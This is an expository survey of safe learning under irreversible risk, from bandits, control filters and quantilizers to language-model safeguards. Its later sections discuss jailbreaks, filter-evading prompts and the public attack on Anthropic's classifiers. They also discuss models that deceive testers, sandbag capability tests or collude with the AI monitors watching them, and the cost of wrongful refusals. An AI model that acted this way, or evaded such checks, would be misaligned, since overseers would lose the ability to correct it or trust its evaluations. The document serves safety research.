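Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the agent knows that button 1 gives a reward of 0.5 every time. In model A, button 2 gives a reward of 1 every time. In model B, pressing it destroys the machine. Let p be the probability that the agent presses button 2 at some point in T rounds. The two models look identical until it does, so p is the same in both. The machine is destroyed with probability p in model B, and the expected regret in model A is at least (1 − p)T/2. An agent with a 99% chance of survival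 in model B has an expected regret of at least 0.495T in model A, nearly as much as if it never tried button 2. A cleverer method of exploration can't help, because the agent can only learn what button 2 does by pressing it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker version called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, or that someone regularly resets the agent. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. An agent in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because no action there is better than any other.

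### A fallback that takes over in time

One form of outside knowledge is a controller that engineers already trust. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described how to use one in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture pairs a simple, verified controller with one that performs well but is too complex to verify. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the 747.

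The method depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits. At each step:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out all the states that the action could lead to before the next check.
3. If they are all in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

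A system that starts in the recoverable set therefore never leaves it, even if the complex controller is a half-trained neural network. But the guarantee depends on the sensors, the simple controller and the monitor's model of the machine. If the recoverable set for an aircraft like the Gripen were calculated without the maximum speed of the control surfaces, it would be too large, and the monitor would switch to the simple controller too late.

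Caution about the model reduces performance. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second in fog with 80 metres of visibility, and the fallback is to brake at 6 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and allows for an acceleration of 3 m/s² between checks. The car could cover 3 metres before the next check and then need 76.5 metres to stop, which is just within the visible distance. If the road might be wet and the brakes might manage only 4 m/s², the monitor has to limit the speed to about 24.6 metres per second. On a dry road, this makes the journey 22% longer with no benefit. Measuring the road's grip would enlarge the recoverable set and avoid this delay.

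Later safety filters often adjust the proposed action instead of switching controllers. Many use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If an action would reduce the function's value by more than a set fraction in one step, the filter replaces it with the closest action that wouldn't. The system can then approach the edge but not cross it, provided the model of its dynamics is right.

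*Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) combined such filters with reinforcement learning. In a car-following simulation, one standard learning algorithm without a filter caused collisions throughout training. In a pendulum simulation, a filter kept the pendulum within a safe region while the agent learned to balance it. The first policy let the pendulum lean to the edge of that region and stay there, while the final policy quickly brought it upright.

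In another of Cheng's simulations, a robot crossed a space full of moving agents, about half of which made no attempt to avoid it. An ordinary filter allowed collisions in 15.0% of 1,000 trials. A robust filter, which also learned how uncertain the other agents' movements were, reduced this to 1.5%. In successful trials, the average distance from collision was almost the same (7.4 against 7.3), so the robust filter didn't keep the robot much further from the other agents. This comparison doesn't measure how much later the robot arrived.

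### Staying close to a baseline's earnings

A company testing new strategies may survive some losses, as long as its total revenue never falls far below what its existing strategy would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this version of the bandit problem. After every round, the learner's total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default option would have earned. The learner knows the default's average reward, μ₀.

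Each time the learner plays the default, the total reward it may lose on trials grows by α times the default's reward. Suppose α is 5% and a new option might give no reward. The learner must play the default 19 times before it can try the new option once, because 19 rewards are 95% of 20. If the new option is in fact better by 0.1 per round, that wait adds 1.9 to the regret. With α = 1%, the wait is 99 rounds and adds 9.9. The waits become shorter as good results accumulate, because the learner no longer has to assume that the option gives no reward.

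With random payoffs, K options and T rounds, Wu and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of order √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors, which they prove is nearly the best possible. The second term is the regret added by the constraint. With ten options, a million rounds, α = 5% and μ₀ = 0.5, it is 400, compared with about 3,160 for the first term. The constraint therefore adds relatively little regret in a long trial, but it can account for most of the regret in a short one. It appears to add more when an adversary chooses the payoffs, at least for the algorithm Wu and colleagues analyse.

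Checking the constraint less often makes it easier to meet. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares algorithms that must meet it in every round with one that must meet it only at set checkpoints. In the experiments, the strict algorithms never broke the constraint but had somewhat higher regret. The checkpoint version fell below the baseline between checks, so a company that needs cash every month couldn't use it with yearly checkpoints.

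*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests health care and investment as applications. But the constraint limits a running total and assumes the default is still available after a bad trial. In the two-button machine, no allowance saved from button 1 can make up for pressing button 2 in model B, because the machine then never pays again.

### Choosing from the best of what a trusted source would do

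Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit unknown harms in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). The designer has a trusted distribution over actions, such as the choices of human operators, and a score that may leave out some serious harm. Picking the highest-scoring action could be disastrous if its high score depends on that omission. A quantilizer instead draws at random from the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, ranked by score.

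Its guarantee has a short proof. Let b(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and let c(a) be any nonnegative cost.

1. The quantilizer discards all but the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to 1. No action's probability therefore exceeds b(a)/q.
2. Its expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times c(a), so it is at most the sum of b(a)c(a)/q.
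3. That sum is 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.1, no expected cost, even one the designer never thought of, can rise more than tenfold. If operators cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000.

No method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A cost could fall on a single action, so a method that limits every possible cost to 1/q times its trusted value must also limit each action's probability to 1/q times its trusted value. Within that limit, a quantilizer maximises the expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it can. This is again Hodges and Lehmann's approach of optimising the average under a cap on the worst case.

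If the scores under the trusted distribution are normal, the gain in the average score is easy to calculate.

| q | Gain in average score (standard deviations) | Largest increase in any expected cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Each tenfold reduction in q adds less to the score than the one before and multiplies the limit on harm by ten.

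The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If operators press button 2 in 1% of decisions and it scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 presses it in 10%. If they never press it, neither does the quantilizer, so it can't discover an improvement that nobody has tried.

Quantilizing repeatedly also weakens the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing once over ten-step plans limits the factor to 10, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over those plans.

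### Asking a mentor

An agent can get more information from a person who answers questions than from a fixed distribution, because it can ask about the situation it is in. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent never observes these probabilities, but in any round it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

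The aim is for the agent's overall chance of survival to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls to zero. The usual goal in online learning, an average regret that tends to zero, is too weak. An extra risk of 0.1% per round is a small average loss, but over 1,000 rounds it means a 63% chance of catastrophe.

To learn anything about situations in which it hasn't asked, the agent must be able to generalise. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. More exactly, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of safety by at most L times the distance between them. Even so, they prove that an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor never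 does. Their construction works as follows:

1. Describe each situation by a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random, and divide this range into many equal sections.
2. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly dangerous, most of all in the middle of the section. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern.
3. Use many more sections than the agent asks questions, but many fewer than there are rounds. The agent then has to guess in most sections and is wrong in about half of them.

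For example, with L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, a wrong action has an average risk of 0.0025%. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 80,000.

The positive theorem excludes such patternless mentors. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Sometimes it also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the method in a general form:

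1. An ordinary learning algorithm, which asks the mentor at random from time to time, predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If that situation is within a distance ε, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor shows.

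The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong predictions, and the distance check limits the extra risk from each one to Lε. If ε shrinks at the right rate as the planned number of rounds T grows, the total extra risk tends to zero.

The number of questions can still be large. If n numbers describe a situation, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls with the number of rounds T as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants. Over a million rounds, that is about 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. With n = 10, the share doesn't reach 10% until T is about 10²². The agent therefore needs a compact description in which similar situations require similar actions, or at least a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar ones.

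The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards in a world that the agent's actions can change permanently, with no resets. The agent's average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and the agent again asks questions in a share of rounds that tends to zero. The algorithm is the same, and because the agent never observes payoffs, its safety bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues therefore apply the bound to payoffs built from transition probabilities, which limits how far the agent's path drifts from the mentor's.

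In Heaven or Hell, the agent asks the mentor which action to take. If the mentor chooses Hell, the agent follows and has no regret, because the theorem compares it only with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do as well as the best policy. That result requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, and it covers only finitely many states and possible worlds.

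### Trusting an estimated model

Engineers often estimate a model from data and then design a controller for it. They can treat the estimate as the truth, which is called certainty equivalence or nominal control, or they can protect against every model consistent with the data.

Recht's *Coarse-ID Control* illustrates the difference with an invented data centre in which three racks of servers heat up by about 1% per step unless cooled. Cooling is expensive, so if noisy data suggest that one rack cools by itself, a nominal controller may hardly cool it.

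For a single rack, let the temperature deviation x change to ax + u + w at each step, where u is the control and w is white noise, and let each step cost x² + 1000u². The true value of a is 1.01. The nominal controller is the LQR controller for the estimated a. The robust controller has the lowest worst-case average cost over all values of a within 0.06 of the estimate. The table shows how much each controller's average cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true system.

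| Estimate of a | Nominal controller | Robust controller |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 (exact) | 0% | 95% |
| 1.00 | 7% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 36% | 53% |
| 0.97 | 308% | 17% |
| 0.95 | unstable | 0% |

The nominal controller is much better when the estimate is good, but it fails when the estimate is 0.06 too low. The robust controller is stable in every row. It does best when the estimate is as low as it can be, because it is always designed for the highest plausible value of a.

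*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that the nominal controller's extra cost is proportional to the square of the estimation error when that error is small. In the example, halving the error from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts the extra cost from 7.3% to 1.7%. The flatness argument applies here too, because a small error in the model causes a proportional error in the controller.

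An earlier robust method by Sarah Dean and colleagues guaranteed only that the extra cost would be at most proportional to the error. Robust design doesn't always add that much cost. With an exact estimate, halving the allowance in the example from 0.01 to 0.005 reduces the robust controller's extra cost from 5.1% to 1.4%. In return for this cost, according to *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (Dean, 2021), least-squares estimation followed by robust design guarantees safety as well as a limit on the extra cost, and the analysis gives the amount of data required.

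The squared-error bound for nominal control applies only when the error is below a threshold that depends on the system. Mania and colleagues also cover controllers that must estimate the state from noisy sensors. Doyle's counterexample shows that the error such controllers can tolerate can be tiny.

In Recht's simulations, nominal control often failed to stabilise the data centre. Robust control did only slightly worse when the error range was estimated from the data than when the exact size of the error was known. Reinforcement learning methods that didn't estimate a model did far worse, even with ten times as much data. But Recht notes that nominal control seems to work quite well in industry. A designer could reasonably use a robust controller while data are scarce and a nominal one once the estimate is good enough to rule out instability.

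### Guarantees from limited data

Designers who test a learned controller usually have to set aside some of their data, which leaves less for the design. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a method that uses all the data for both purposes:

1. Start with a simple initial design and an empty training set.
2. Test the current design on all the examples outside the training set.
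3. If any fail, add the worst one to the training set, redesign and return to step 2.
4. If none fail, stop.

The bound on the probability of failure in a new case is lower when the final training set contains fewer examples. The final design depends only on the training set, so all the other examples are evidence that it works. The bound holds for any design algorithm and any distribution, provided the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases.

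In one test, a simulated drone had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering unsafe areas. With 50 recorded wind sequences, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed an average success probability of over 64%. A standard method, which first builds a set of models likely to contain the true one, guaranteed 38%. On a simple control problem with 128 examples, Pick-to-Learn's average bound on the probability of excessive cost was 29.4%, compared with 35.3% for an established alternative. The actual probabilities were 16.4% and 17.9%. In a third test, the methods had to find a region containing the final state of an oscillating system. With an average risk bound of 3.4%, Pick-to-Learn's region was more than 10% smaller than those of two methods that set data aside.

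These are better designs and tighter guarantees, but a 64% chance of success is far too low when failure is irreversible. By the paper's formula, bounding the failure probability at one in 100 million with 99% confidence would take about 650 million independent examples, even if the initial design passed every test.

Cheng reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. If a car plans two seconds ahead and each plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a safety violation, a violation occurs about every 33 minutes. Cheng estimates that human drivers achieve a rate of one in 100 million or better. In the research Cheng surveyed, the target was almost never stricter than one in a thousand.

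Cheng tested common models of uncertainty on recordings of German motorway traffic. The conditions were generous, since the test situations resembled the training situations and the models were told in advance which lane each car would end up in. Predictions based on the normal distribution were reasonable for events with a probability of at least 1%, but badly wrong for rarer ones. A method that made no assumption about the shape of the distribution needed data in proportion to the rarity of the event. If this trend holds, events with a probability of one in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

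The figure of trillions is a long extrapolation, and a driver who leaves the predicted region doesn't necessarily cause a crash, so the predictions may not have to be so reliable. But Cheng supports the trend with a theorem that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of error. Each component can be less reliable if the components fail independently. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times and their errors are independent, both miss it only once in 100 million times. But the errors of two predictors of the same driver's behaviour are unlikely to be independent.

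Even with better prediction of rare events, preparing for them would still restrict how a car can drive. The region that allows for one-in-a-million movements by a nearby car extends into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard to drive alongside that car. Cheng therefore proposes "behavioral contracts", under which each driver is responsible for avoiding certain actions. A car can then plan efficiently and is safe as long as everyone keeps to the contract. If someone breaks it, the guarantee no longer holds, but the contract can be used to identify who was responsible.

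## Language models since 2018: preventing severe misuse or failure while staying useful

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its environment includes all the texts a user might enter, so nobody can test it on more than a tiny share of them.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million and receives 100 million requests a day. Its average performance is excellent, but it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. A developer might accept that rate if the dangerous answers were bad cooking advice, but average performance is the wrong measure when a single answer could help someone cause an irreversible disaster.

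Since at least 2018, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have used this argument to call for worst-case assurance. Many of them worry less about a system that behaves erratically in an unfamiliar situation than about one that stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. Preventing every mistake is probably impossible. Ruling out the competent pursuit of a wrong goal is a narrower aim, and there are three main ideas for achieving it:

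- **Adversarial training**, familiar from image classifiers. Here the search is for inputs that cause a catastrophic output, and it may miss rare failures. If reaching the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a day of searching finds 16, and a thousand times as much computing finds only ten more.
- **Verification.** A proof shows that no input leads to a catastrophic output. This requires a precise definition of catastrophe and a proof about an enormous network. One suggestion is to use a slow but trusted system as the definition, and to prove that the fast system never does anything the slow one would reject.
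- **Transparency.** Researchers inspect the model's internal computation. A model can pursue a bad goal competently only with skills it acquired in training, so signs of the problem may show up on ordinary inputs. But if developers keep discarding models that look dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangers they can't recognise.

All three become harder when the model is more capable than the people checking it, so most proposals also have other AI systems help those people.

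### Reasons to assume the worst

One reason people assume the worst about AI systems is that an opponent may be looking for the weak point. If only one action in a billion would get past a team of reviewers, a randomly chosen action will almost never be that one, but a capable system trying to deceive the reviewers might find it.

Even without an opponent, training can also produce a bad system because most of the systems it could produce are bad. Probabilities then matter again, because if half the systems that training might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one may be about a half.

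A third reason is convenience. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones.

One objection is that optimising for the worst case may be easy even when an acceptable worst case is hard to reach. Suppose that for every available language model, some prompt produces the same forbidden instructions. All the models then have the same worst-case loss, so all of them are minimax, including one that never refuses anything. Yet none meets the requirement that a model never give the instructions. The worst case can still be useful if the designer asks for less, such as low regret or preventing one particular kind of disaster.

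### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes what would happen as a result of the AI system's output.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
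3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

They consider testing alone inadequate. OpenAI had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

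The guarantee depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A plan that is certain to be safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over 1,000.

Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

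Dickson considers biology harder still. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life was at the limit of what researchers could do, and predicting the effect of a new virus might mean simulating a human body for years. A commenter on his article objects that Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower checks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Their paper includes this example, which requires only a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way of matching them. But it also proposes a system that bounds the risk of harm from any sequence, and Dickson's objection applies to that.

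Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools, and that adding a world model doesn't solve the problem because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

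*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof of safety in the model also holds in reality, even if the model also allows for some things that couldn't happen. The set of possibilities it allows works like an uncertainty set in robust optimisation, where a larger set also rules out more of the useful actions.

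The reply also recommends guarantees over short periods. A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup if the two differ, much as in Sha's Simplex architecture. This works for a machine with a known safe state, but it is harder to see what the backup would be for a chatbot that has already given someone dangerous information.

### Safeguards in layers

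Google DeepMind's plan relies on methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, and doubt that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time.

Developers guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting the model from theft. They also limit the model's permissions and monitor it constantly in case it has the wrong goals. A monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one.

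Combining layers of defense, like combining sensors in a car, adds much protection only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker has an incentive to look for attacks that get past all of them. An AI monitor might even cooperate with the model it monitors. Shah and colleagues suggest using weaker, trusted models as monitors to reduce this risk.

Developers would support a claim of safety with a structured argument called a safety case. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm. This stops working as models improve, and a model with bad goals might deliberately do badly in capability tests. The next option is to show that the safeguards would contain even a hostile model. To test this, a team takes control of the model and tries to cause a harmless imitation of a disaster.

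As with other tests, a failed attack doesn't prove a system is safe, since real attackers may have more time or better ideas. Shah and colleagues compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They say researchers don't yet know how to turn the difficulty of an attack into an estimate of overall risk.

The approach also assumes that AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing and research that go into them. The safeguards therefore only have to work for models somewhat more capable than today's. In this report's terms, the approach makes the problem manageable by using a smaller set E, which is reasonable as long as someone checks that new models still belong to it.

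The two camps are closer than the criticism suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues also want several layers of defence and support cheaper methods in the meantime. Shah and colleagues say that proofs about a model's behaviour are currently feasible only for small networks, but that proofs about parts of a larger system may be attainable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise allows for guarantees that cover only some modules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the software around AI systems, and predicts that AI-written code will make it much cheaper. Hatfield-Dodds also favours this use of AI, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. The camps disagree mainly over whether a proof could ever cover a general-purpose system's effects on the world.

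### Why rare behaviour can come back

Training can make a harmful behaviour very rare without removing it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will then bring the behaviour back.

They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

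1. Before any prompt, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are α to 1 − α.
2. Each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources.
3. For text typical of the ill-behaved source, the logarithm of this ratio averages more than some positive number β per sentence.
4. A long enough prompt of this kind therefore makes the ill-behaved source dominate, however small α was.

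Reaching even odds takes roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences. With β = 1, that is 14 sentences when α is one in a million and 21 when it is one in a billion, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only seven sentences.

Training might even make step 3 easier. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that training with human feedback, a common method, makes the two sources easier to tell apart. Suppose it reduces α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raises β from 0.5 to 1. The average user would see far less bad behaviour, but the required prompt would still be about 14 sentences long.

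In the same framework, a fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt needed to cause bad behavior, but only by a finite amount. Generating several answers and choosing the best one doesn't guarantee a good answer either, because a prompt can make nearly all of them bad.

The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved source stays distinguishable from the other however long the text becomes. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, but that alone doesn't satisfy this assumption. Prompt length also matters. If α is one in a million and each sentence adds exactly 1 to the log odds, ten sentences raise the weight of the ill-behaved source to only about 2%. The theorem covers only the model's own output, so it doesn't rule out protection from a separate system that blocks the answer.

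### Limits on filters and verifiers

Separate filters also have limits. In 2025, Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, there are language models that no efficient prompt filter can protect. A prompt can hide a request in a form that the model has enough computing power to decode but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless prompt. They also found a setting in which filtering the output would take too much computation.

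These results show only that such models exist, and they concern filters with much less computing power than the model. A stronger filter may do better, but it uses more computation on every request, including harmless ones.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove every obstacle to verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that some individual cases contain more information than a fixed formal system can handle. This limit applies to any verifier that never certifies anything false and whose proofs a computer could list one by one. No such verifier can settle every case, but a developer needs a proof for only one system and may be able to design that system to make a proof possible.

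### Steering a model while it runs

Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, which is called steering. They find the difference between the activity that accompanies good answers and the activity that accompanies bad ones, then add it to the model's internal state. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies how the strength of this change, r, affects safety and usefulness.

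Their measure of safety, B, is the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one. If B₀ is its value without steering, they prove that

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + artanh B₀),

where Δ measures how clearly the change separates acceptable from unacceptable answers, and λ how strongly it affects the model's final layer. Put more simply, steering multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by at least e^(2Δλr). For moderate B₀, B rises roughly in proportion to r at first.

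Usefulness is the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question. The change affects such answers more or less at random. With some constants combined into a single number c, and others set to their most favourable values, the bound is

P ≤ P₀/(P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + cr²)).

Near r = 0 this falls in proportion to r². The table gives both bounds for an illustrative model with Δλ = 1 and c = 1. The model starts with a 25% chance of answering a harmful request acceptably and a 90% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly.

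| Strength of steering | Acceptable answer, at least | Correct answer, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 88% |
| 1 | 71% | 82% |
| 2 | 95% | 64% |
| 3 | 99% | 47% |

The flatness argument applies here too. The model is near its most useful without steering, so a small amount of steering reduces its usefulness only slightly.

The second bound is an upper limit, however, so it proves that strong steering does damage, but not that weak steering is harmless. The evidence that weak steering is harmless comes from experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered models towards and away from harmful and racist answers, measured their performance on factual questions and programming, and found that both curves roughly matched the predictions. Researchers at Anthropic saw similar trends when they steered the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model.

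The guarantee also weakens under attack. If a prompt reduces the chance of an acceptable answer to one in 20,000, the model in the table needs a strength of about 5 to raise that chance back to 50%. At that strength, its chance of answering an ordinary question correctly is at most 26%. The first bound assumes that the change separates good from bad answers for the given prompt, and an attacker would look for a prompt where it doesn't.

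Wolf and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which one steering method reduced the success rate of attacks from 50% to under 15%, with some loss of usefulness. Another method brought the rate below 1%, while the rate was over 10% with additional training and over 30% with instructions in the prompt.

### Measuring attacks and wrongful refusals

A safeguard that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so the rate of successful attacks means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. In 2025, Anthropic published both rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

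An early version of the classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards on most forbidden questions. But it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In an automated test, a later version reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

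Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get dangerous help. At these rates, for every million requests, the classifiers would stop nine or ten of the ten such attempts and refuse about 3,800 harmless requests. Refusing that many harmless requests is justified if each attempt could lead to a disaster, but not if it could lead only to embarrassment.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor to its 2025 system. The successor examines the whole conversation. It screens every request with a check that takes very little computation and is based partly on the model's internal activity, and a stronger classifier examines only the requests that look suspicious. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of a version that applied the full conversation check to everything. Better engineering reduced both wrongful refusals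 and computation, so the 2025 system can't have achieved the best possible trade-off between them.

Even so, the 4.4% success rate is an average over the attacks in one test. An attacker can try repeatedly, as with image classifiers that resist most perturbations but not all. A developer can suspend an account after a few attempts, but attackers learn from their failures and share what works. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, several participants got past all eight levels within days, one with a universal jailbreak.

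A low rate can still be very useful, because a safeguard that takes an expert a week to defeat stops most people who would misuse the model. The low rate is evidence of how difficult an attack is for the kinds of attacker who took part in the test.

### Different access for different users

Some requests are hard to classify because the same answer helps both legitimate users and attackers. For example, a description of a software flaw is useful for both repairing and exploiting it. Removing the knowledge from the model would solve this problem, but Shah and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this, and that it might damage legitimate uses too much.

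One proposal is to restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and purposes. Suppose 10,000 people want help with software flaws and 100 of them are malicious. If the model refuses everyone, it denies help to 9,900 legitimate users. If vetting admits 90% of the legitimate users and 2% of the malicious ones, 8,910 legitimate users and two malicious ones get help. Whether two is acceptable depends on how much harm one malicious user could do. Two may be acceptable for an ordinary software flaw, but for a weapon that could kill millions the limit might have to be zero, and then even good vetting isn't enough.

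Vetting works because it provides information that the text of a request doesn't contain. That information lets a developer apply strict safeguards to the public and looser ones to people with a legitimate need, instead of choosing a single compromise for everyone. But the strict safeguards still restrict legitimate users who fail the vetting or never apply, such as a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software and has no institution to vouch for them.

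The protection also depends on keeping the model secure, since a thief could run it without the safeguards. It covers only one developer's model, and as Shah and colleagues point out, an attacker who meets strong safeguards can switch to another company's less secure system. The first company's restrictions then still limit its legitimate users but do little to hinder the attacker.
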